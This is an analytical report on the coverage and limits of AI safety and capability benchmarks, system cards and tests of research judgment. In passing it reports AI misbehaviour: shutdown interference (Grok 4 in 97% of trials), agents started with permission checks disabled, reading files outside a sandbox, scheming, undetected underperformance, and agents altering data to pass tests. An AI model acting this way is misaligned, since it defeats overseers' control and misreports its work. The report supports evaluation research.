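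The two smallest counts are also the least certain. The researchers added benchmarks until new batches revealed no new patterns, which happened after about 160, and then continued to 210 to make sure. This method is sensible for learning about common practices but poor for counting rare ones, since a type of benchmark that makes up 1% of the field has a one in five chance of being absent from the first 160. The search also required the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract, so it would miss many open-ended studies, which are the most likely to find something unexpected.

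Some of the coding is also debatable. For example, LMMs-Eval, which addresses the leakage of test questions into training data, is coded as an unknown known. Such leakage is a weakness of tests rather than a danger from a model, and one doubtful entry matters in a cell with only five entries. The researchers advise reading the counts as trends.

### Can a benchmark test for an unknown unknown?

Strictly speaking, a benchmark cannot test for an unknown risk, because nobody can write a scoring rule for a failure they haven't imagined. The two benchmarks in the last cell are there because they were exploratory. In one of them, researchers had language models write large numbers of test questions, and the answers revealed tendencies that nobody had anticipated, including sycophancy. The label depends on what people knew when the study appeared, so the same questions would count as a test of a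 known risk today, now that evaluators know about sycophancy and have tests for it.

The researchers accept that nobody can list the unknowns, but they still want benchmark builders to look for them, because an undiscovered failure can hurt people. They recommend open-ended methods, such as automated searches for new failures and contributions from the people a system affects.

That is good advice about exploration, but it doesn't mean the near-empty cell reflects a shortage of benchmarks, because explorers have to find and describe a failure before anyone can build a standard test for it. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had begun that process. Exploration also can't show how much remains undiscovered. If experts spend a month with a model and find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

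### What agent benchmarks cover

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* sorts benchmarks by risk instead of familiarity. It covers 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026, some of which have more than one main subject.

| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of agents | 9 | Collusion, joint fraud, leaks between agents, harmful behaviour that spreads |
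| Memory | 7 | Whether false information in an agent's stored records changes what it does |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Self-replication, sabotage, resistance to shutdown |
| Privacy | 6 | Leaks of sensitive data through tools or messages |
| Prompt injection | 5 | Whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads |
| Unsafe use of tools | 5 | Harmful mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account |
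| Direct misuse | 4 | Whether an agent carries out a harmful request |
| Improper means to a goal | 4 | Whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target |
| Effects on surroundings | 3 | Household hazards |
| Robustness | 0 | – |

The six benchmarks on autonomy are all from 2025 or 2026. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power. Another benchmark used more than 100,000 trials with 13 models to test whether they would interfere with their own shutdown. Grok 4 did so in 97% of its trials. The field as a whole therefore has some coverage of self-replication and evading oversight, although *Bench-2-CoP* reports zero for both. *Bench-2-CoP* also reports zero coverage of automating AI research, but that result has no counterpart here because the list of risks doesn't include it.

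Testing agents in groups can reveal problems that testing a single agent would miss. AgentLeak follows private data through 1,000 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. Checking only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the leaks, because agents also passed data to one another in internal messages. In MAGPIE, agents have to share enough information to finish a joint task without revealing secrets. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to half of the sensitive information, even with explicit instructions to protect it and no attacker. None of the nine benchmarks tests how one agent's mistake spreads through a chain of others.

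Robustness here means that an agent acts consistently and does not let errors build up. A benchmark of robustness might give an agent the same request in five wordings and check whether it behaves safely every time.

The counts depend largely on the judgement of the one researcher who assigned the marks, so a difference of one or two benchmarks between categories means little. Three language models then checked the marks for errors and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells. They had seen the existing marks, so the researchers don't treat this as independent agreement.

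### Why a filled cell can be shallow

Seven benchmarks cover memory. Six of them deal only with memory, and in all six the danger comes from planted false or hostile material. None tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent's working memory fills up and its software condenses earlier messages into a summary that omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The researchers cite real cases in which agents took destructive actions after losing such instructions. A health service that saw seven benchmarks marked under memory could easily assume that somebody had tested for this failure.

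The setting can also limit what a test shows. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks run in *sandboxes*, isolated environments in which an agent cannot affect real systems. Only five use more realistic settings, four with real software in isolated containers and one with live websites. Twenty-six benchmarks also give the agent a small, fixed set of tools. An agent may behave safely in such a test because it has no means of doing harm, or because it isn't competent enough. WASP, a test of web agents, calls the second case "security by incompetence". Another example is the robot design that never refused a dangerous household task but usually failed to complete it.

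*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* concludes that realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour. It compares OpenAgentSafety, where agents with real tools behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools and the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The conclusion is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and definitions of failure. Running the same tasks with both real and imitated tools would be a much better test.

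Small changes to an evaluation's set-up can greatly change its results. In one benchmark, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that the operators don't share) from 59% to 3%. A score from either version would poorly predict how often an agent with a different set of tools would scheme.

Another 24 of the benchmarks measure safety without measuring usefulness. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 99% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones. A safety-only benchmark would rank B above A, and a model that refused everything above both. Twelve benchmarks report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them in one score, and one tests specifically for needless refusals.

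Most benchmarks also treat all failures as equally bad. Of the 210 in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The researchers use copyright to show what a failure rate leaves out:

expected yearly loss = failure rate × share of requests that are relevant × chance of a penalty × requests per year × size of the penalty

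The researchers multiply 0.6%, about 1%, 0.2%, 3.65 million and $31,591 to get about $14,000. Raising the penalty from $31,591 to $2.9 million, near the top of the range in past court awards, gives about $1.3 million at the same failure rate. The inputs are rough, and the researchers offer the calculation only as an illustration. Past awards at least provide a scale for copyright, but there is no such record for an engineered epidemic, and its severity could outweigh every other term.

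### Whether the tests agree

To see whether different tests identify the same models as unsafe, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests misuse, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. The researchers summarised the agreement with *Kendall's W*:

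W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If two tests both rank three models 1, 2, 3, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second test reverses the order, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

If models were ranked at random on m benchmarks, W would average 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, because some models would do well more than once by luck. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10, which is below the chance value and corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. Random rankings would produce a W at least this high about 94% of the time, so there is no sign that the benchmarks agree.

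Ten of the eleven models tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark separates only one model from the rest. The conclusion holds whether W is corrected for ties or InjecAgent is dropped. Recalculating W from the published scores with the standard tie correction gives about 0.19. Dropping InjecAgent gives about the same value, compared with 0.33 expected by chance for three benchmarks.

Safety benchmarks can rank the same models in different orders because they test different abilities. For example, a model can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions. This disagreement doesn't make the benchmarks bad, but it does mean that a score on one of them can't be treated as a measure of safety in general.

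The disagreement between the two prompt injection tests is more worrying. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent and none on AgentDojo. A coverage matrix would mark both tests in the same column despite their opposite results.

A failure rate of exactly 100% for models from three companies is also suspicious. The researchers consider it genuine, partly because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same pattern. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, W would rise to about 0.56, well above chance. Reading a sample of the transcripts would show whether the attacks succeeded.

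### What developers report

Developers publish the results of their own tests in *system cards*, reports that accompany new models. Two from September 2026 show what such tests add. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers what the company then called its most capable model. Both companies have since released newer models.

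| Subject | Finding | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic: could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one | Judgement held with "some uncertainty" |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI: meets the company's Critical threshold | – |
| Influence campaigns | Anthropic: scores in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation | Inconclusive, because the test seems saturated and its targets are simulated |
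| Automated AI research | Anthropic: well below the company's own researchers | – |
| Evading monitoring | OpenAI: can underperform in tests without detection | Comes from tests that told the model to evade its monitors |
| Catastrophe through misalignment | Anthropic: risk is low, no longer "very low" | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |

The clearest omission is the risk from groups of agents. Anthropic's table of contents lists multi-agent tests only under capabilities and has no section on collusion or on errors that spread between agents. Yet Anthropic's monitoring of its own use found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic also has a section on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

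Coverage of manipulation varies between companies. OpenAI says its safety framework anticipated dangerous biological, chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. That list omits harmful manipulation, which is one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice specifies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published results from manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro.

Companies also reach a point at which their tests can no longer rule a risk out. Before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, a model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

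- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

An isolated test can only approximate "many" real critical systems. The results are evidence, and somebody still has to judge whether they are enough.

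OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but at that rate about 2,100 of every million attacks would still succeed. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

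Some conclusions in system cards depend on tests of another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but any mistake in the earlier model's assessment carries over to the new one. A few weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate of alignment risk from very low to low.

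### Advice to a regulator

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, Vanschoren (2025) describes cybersecurity testing as "quite mature" and mentions several efforts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He says tests of manipulation and loss of control are in their "early stages". He wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, using the third draft of the Code of Practice. It gives his own view, not necessarily the Commission's.

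The system cards published a year later broadly fit this ranking. OpenAI reached a firm conclusion about cyberattacks, while Anthropic's test of influence campaigns was inconclusive. But Vanschoren's only example for loss of control is METR's time horizon. The ability to finish longer tasks could make an uncontrolled agent more dangerous, but it does not show whether the agent would resist correction. The newer benchmarks on shutdown and sabotage test this more directly.

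Vanschoren recommends testing in two tiers to save money. Every general-purpose model would first go through cheap capability tests and efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, triggered a warning in those checks or were meant for high-risk uses would need the more expensive tests. This plan is weak because the first tier relies on tests for manipulation and loss of control, the two kinds he considers least developed. A model with modest general ability could pass an immature manipulation test and never be given the better ones.

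He considers benchmarks insufficient on their own and calls probing by human experts indispensable, because skilled attackers can get around fixed tests, which can also miss unforeseen harms. He suggests that regulators review safety benchmarks every six months.

### How much do private tests and experts add?

Developers can fairly object that maps of public benchmarks underestimate what they know, because their purpose-built tests and outside experts cover much that those benchmarks lack. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, looking for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had METR test how far its model could speed up AI research, and METR's findings were consistent with the company's assessment. Experts can also notice behaviour that no scoring rule covers. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model read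 files outside its isolated environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

This objection is largely right for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Laboratory trials with people can add evidence on biology that no question set provides.

The objection is weaker as a reason for outsiders to feel reassured. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's system card for two earlier models and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on internal software and proprietary methods. METR did see unpublished evidence, and judged Anthropic's monitoring to be worse than the public material had suggested. Private tests also saturate, as the influence campaign test did, and they share the main weakness of public tests when their targets are simulated.

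Private tests also do not fill every gap in the public ones. Nine public benchmarks cover groups of agents, but all nine run in sandboxes with restricted tools. A developer that runs thousands of agents together is much better placed to study how errors and bad behaviour spread among them, and could publish the results without revealing anything useful to a weapons maker.

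## Abilities that resist testing

An empty column in a coverage matrix may mean that nobody has bothered to build a test, or that nobody knows how to build one. A large developer could fairly easily build the missing benchmark for mistakes that spread from agent to agent, but it is much harder to test whether a model chooses good research questions. Six obstacles account for most of the difficulty, and evaluators can get around most of them, though the workarounds have drawbacks.

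### Six obstacles

Many tasks have no answer key. Thousands of different letters could console a grieving customer, so a program can't grade a new letter by checking it against a list. The evaluator has to ask people which letter is better or wait to see how the customer responds.

Experts often disagree when they judge such work. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

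agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had professionals compare pieces of office work, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. That makes q, the chance that a single grader is right, about 0.82, so a majority of three graders would be right about 92% of the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, and their initial agreement was only 53%. That makes q about 0.62, and a majority vote would need 27 researchers to be right 90% of the time. Adding judges helps only if one answer really is better. If one expert prizes originality and another prefers a project likely to succeed, a vote only shows how many people hold each view.

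Some results take months or years to appear, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. Evaluators can instead use old cases with known results, or tasks with quick results. But old cases may be in the model's training data, and quick tasks leave out choices whose benefits take longer to appear.

*Tacit skill* is know-how that people gain by practice and can't fully put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Written questions can't fully test it, but its results are often easy to check, such as whether the cells live or die.

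Success may also depend on other people. *Edustories* (2026) is a collection of real classroom cases in which experts and models predict whether a teacher's intervention worked. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time, and the best model 58%. The outcome depends on pupils, parents and classmates, whom a written case describes only in part. Matching the experts would show that a model is good at reading case notes, but would be little evidence that it could calm a class. Benchmark builders often leave such work out. GDPval excludes tasks that require people to communicate with one another, and METR acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, that its time-horizon tasks involve no other agents.

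Finally, some tasks stop being useful tests if they stay the same. A request for an original idea no longer tests originality once good answers are public and models can learn them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by asking models to propose experiments based on papers less than ten weeks old. Such a test needs new material every time, so a higher score next year could be due to better models or easier papers.

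### Research judgment

*Research judgment*, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose questions and experiments worth the effort. It matters more as AI systems take over running experiments and writing them up. Most of the obstacles to testing apply to it, but evaluators have found several ways to measure parts of it.

One way to test prediction is to ask about outcomes that are already known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for bypassing a model's safety training, and asked models to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea that appeared after the main model's training data ended, so the model couldn't just remember the result. Off-the-shelf models scored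 about 50%. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search the literature scored 77%.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs in their own specialty. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, which could be due to luck. But the researchers do seem to have been close to guessing, because they agreed with the majority 75% of the time on average, and five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than most researchers would spend before committing months to an idea.

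The scoring was stricter for the models than for the people. Each model was given every pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and had to answer correctly both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the off-the-shelf models' 50% was better than chance.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model that they trained for the task scored 77.1%, while GPT-5 without such training scored 61.1%. Before training, the small model scored between 20% and 30%. Random guessing between two options would score about 50%, so bad judgment alone does not explain the low score, and the model probably gave many inconsistent or unusable answers. In both studies, testing only untrained models would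 have greatly underestimated what training could bring out. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) had already shown similar results outside AI research.

These tests have definite answers because they cover only part of research judgment. Other people came up with both ideas and set the goal. An idea can also score higher on a benchmark and still not be worth pursuing.

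Baig and colleagues instead used experts' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Using the revised scores and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points.

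This filtering produced a usable answer key, but it removed the close calls, where good judgment is hardest to find. Experts can also agree and be wrong. The majority vote in the study by Wen and colleagues was no better than chance at predicting which idea would work.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured judgment by its results. They gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data, and let each model decide which experiments to run. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carried them out. This keeps a model's programming ability from affecting its score. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each became the baseline. The main measure is

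compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

The choice of measure strongly affects how fast progress looks. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. Improvement usually slows towards the end of a run, so a slightly better result may represent a large saving in time.

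Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and kept them secret so models could not train on them. Their results are good evidence that a model can choose efficient experiments for a problem someone has already picked, but they don't show whether it can pick the problem.

Kanke tested that choice more fully. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small experiments, forecast the results and ranked their own proposals. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, which research groups can rarely do. Model auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than the experiment each model wrote down first.

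The models therefore seem better at producing worthwhile experiments than at choosing among them. But two of the three auditors were also contestants. No experiment could run for more than 45 minutes on one processor, so a model with good judgment about slow, ambitious projects would have had little chance to show it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models by how closely the whole range of their proposals matches the research a community chose to do. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short, mainly because they were worse at choosing concrete approaches than at finding broad directions. This method avoids panels of judges, but it would penalize a model for having a better idea than the community.

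### How much research an AI leads

A company can also measure how much of its research it hands over to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking this share along with agent oversight and computing power use. Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Campbell (2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

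The estimate is useful evidence about delegation, partly because it describes real work, which a benchmark can only imitate. If the rating method stayed the same, small rating errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

The share of projects Claude leads doesn't show whether it has good research judgment. People may hand over a project because they trust the model's choices, or because the project is routine. Claude models may also be generous when they rate Claude's contribution, and checking that would require an independent sample of human ratings. The share also depends on what counts as a project. If Claude led 26 of 100 projects, then led another 100 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, counting every project equally would raise its share from 26% to 63%, although people would still lead as many projects as before.

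Leading a project is also very different from deciding what a company should study. Kanke cites METR's assessment of agents inside four leading companies, which found no sign that any company let agents decide its research priorities or spending.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more direct test by Anthropic. Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, and its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article presents this score both as how often Claude matched the human researcher's choice and as how often it made a better one. The difference matters because a model that always copied the researcher would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

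CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its new measures. This would make the measures more credible, but they would still track delegation rather than judgment.

### Tacit skill in a real laboratory

Written biology tests measure what a model knows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet with AI blocked. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed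 the results.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

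Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main outcome, but too few people succeeded for the trial to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

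Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a significant main outcome would have been.

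*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4 (the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio). This is a much larger benefit than the laboratory estimate of 1.4, although the participants and tasks differed. Even on the computer, AI made no clear difference to a long written task in virology.

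Experts usually write the questions in biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text describes poorly. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

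The trial also suggests that it is risky to decide in advance which skills resist testing. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a mentor.

Participants had access to mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Much stronger models have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, because later users will have better tools and more practice with AI. The results are therefore no reassurance about current models, but the same method could be used to test them. A repeat would be expensive, since the participants alone spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory.

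### Judging open-ended work

GDPval tests whether models can produce professional work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. An expert in the same occupation compares a model's work with a person's, without being told which is which, and chooses the better one or calls a tie. In 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of the time.

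Epoch AI notes that the GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. A model that won 30 comparisons in 100 and tied 18 would score 30% on the first measure and 48% on the second, so scores are comparable only if they use the same measure.

Each comparison took over an hour. The main results used 220 tasks, with three attempts per model and three graders per attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons for each model, which would take one person roughly a working year. An automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheaper option, but not a full substitute for people.

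Comparing two pieces of work shows which is better, but both could be unusable. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) adds a standard closer to what a customer cares about. Agents attempt real freelance projects that somebody had paid for, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

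That rise shows that evaluators can track progress in open-ended work without an answer key. Scores also depend heavily on which work is tested. Models in 2025 matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on almost none of the freelance projects, probably partly because GDPval's tasks are self-contained, come with complete instructions, and don't rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

Even a realistic task can have a shallow scoring rule. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check the result, including whether the script runs and leaves a file in the right place, but none checks that the file lists the right users. Adding one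 check caught all three faulty scripts that Hua and colleagues tried.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to score automatically, so it is useful for comparing automatic scores with human judgment. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged none ready to use.

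Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task. But four is a small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were ready to use, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four was.

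METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides much better evidence. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers, who decide what enters their projects, reviewed 296 changes written by AI without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. METR allowed for this inconsistency with the formula

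adjusted rate = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that human scoring cut one model's time horizon from about 50 minutes to eight.

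METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had only one attempt, whereas programmers normally revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example of valid solutions failing because the tests require a function with a particular name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check one specific change, not every possible solution. Excessive strictness seems to be a smaller problem than excessive leniency in METR's sample, where maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues.

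A mark for programming in a coverage matrix may therefore mean only that somebody has tested whether the code works. Writing code that is fit to keep is a separate ability, and far fewer tests measure it. METR also points out that developers increasingly train models on automatically scored tasks. If that makes models better at whatever a program can score, automatic benchmarks will most overestimate their ability to do work that programs can't score.

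### Impossible to measure, or only expensive?

Some people would say that an ability like research judgment is unmeasurable in principle. To know whether a choice was good, an evaluator must know what would have happened after a different choice, which no one can observe. People also disagree about which results are valuable, so a score reflects the preferences of whoever designed the test.

For most of these abilities, the evidence better supports the opposite view, that they can be measured but doing so takes a lot of resources. Kanke had agents attempt every experiment, including those the models ranked last, to see how each turned out. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skill without having to describe it, by checking whether the cells were alive. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work that has no answer key, have risen from 2.5% to 41.3%.

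More money would not make every ability testable, however. An evaluator can run five small experiments from each model, but nobody can run ten versions of a ten-year research programme under the same conditions. Adding more judges also can't settle a disagreement about values. Evaluators can still measure parts of the ability, or how well a model serves one stated set of values.

A reader who finds an empty column can ask what a convincing test would require at minimum. The table applies this question to gaps from this section and earlier ones.

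| Gap | What a good test would require | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a script uploads the right data | One more automatic check | Neglect |
| Whether an agent forgets "confirm before acting" when its software condenses its memory | A long session and a check on whether it asks | Neglect |
| Whether a telephone assistant treats accents equally | Recordings from many speakers | Neglect and moderate cost |
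| Whether current models help novices in a laboratory | Another large trial | High cost |
| Whether a model's advice improves teaching | Random assignment of real classrooms for months | High cost, and results that may arrive after the model is obsolete |
| Which research field deserves the next ten years | Knowledge of how the rejected fields would have turned out | Partly unmeasurable |

The last column can change if a new method makes an expensive test cheap. Automatic graders may do this for office work once they agree closely enough with experts. When a full test isn't feasible, the map can still include partial evidence, such as a model's record at predicting the results of small experiments, as long as the mark shows which part of the ability that evidence covers.

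## Why gaps stay open

Some gaps persist even though a test would be cheap and useful. For instance, one extra automatic check would show whether an agent's script uploads the right data. These gaps usually persist because the people who could build the test, pay for it or publish the results would gain little from doing so.

### Who pays and who benefits

A published benchmark is a *public good*: any number of people can use it at once, and its builder can't easily exclude those who haven't paid. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that private builders therefore invest too little. In their model, a builder receives only a fraction α of the value that a test creates, so it keeps improving the test only while

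α × value of the next improvement > cost of that improvement

Users as a group would benefit from every improvement whose full value exceeds its cost.

The table uses invented figures for a test of how well telephone assistants understand different accents. Each accent costs $30,000 to record, and the builder receives a quarter of the benefit through fees and reputation (α = 0.25).

| Accent | Value to all users | Value to the builder | Worth $30,000 to users? | Does the builder record it? |
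|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $200,000 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $110,000 | $27,500 | Yes | No |
| Third | $70,000 | $17,500 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $40,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| Fifth | $20,000 | $5,000 | No | No |

The builder stops after one accent, although the next three would cost $90,000 and give users $220,000 of value. A coverage matrix would then mark speech as covered, but the test would include only one accent. No individual user has a reason to pay for the other three. If 40 health services shared the benefit of the second accent equally, each would gain $2,750, far less than the cost of recording it.

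The model shows the direction of the problem but not its size, which depends on α, a fraction that varies from test to test. A company can advertise a good score on a benchmark it built, but a test that exposes a fault in its AI model mostly helps customers and rivals. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too few independent tests and too many that make the companies that built them look good.

### What evaluations cost

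Running a benchmark used to be cheap compared with training a model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) documents that costs have risen sharply as evaluators have moved from short questions to long tasks.

| Evaluation | What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent attempts a set of tasks that combine reasoning and tool use | $8 to $2,800 |
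| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning contests | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, eight times | An estimate of how consistent the agents are | $320,000 |

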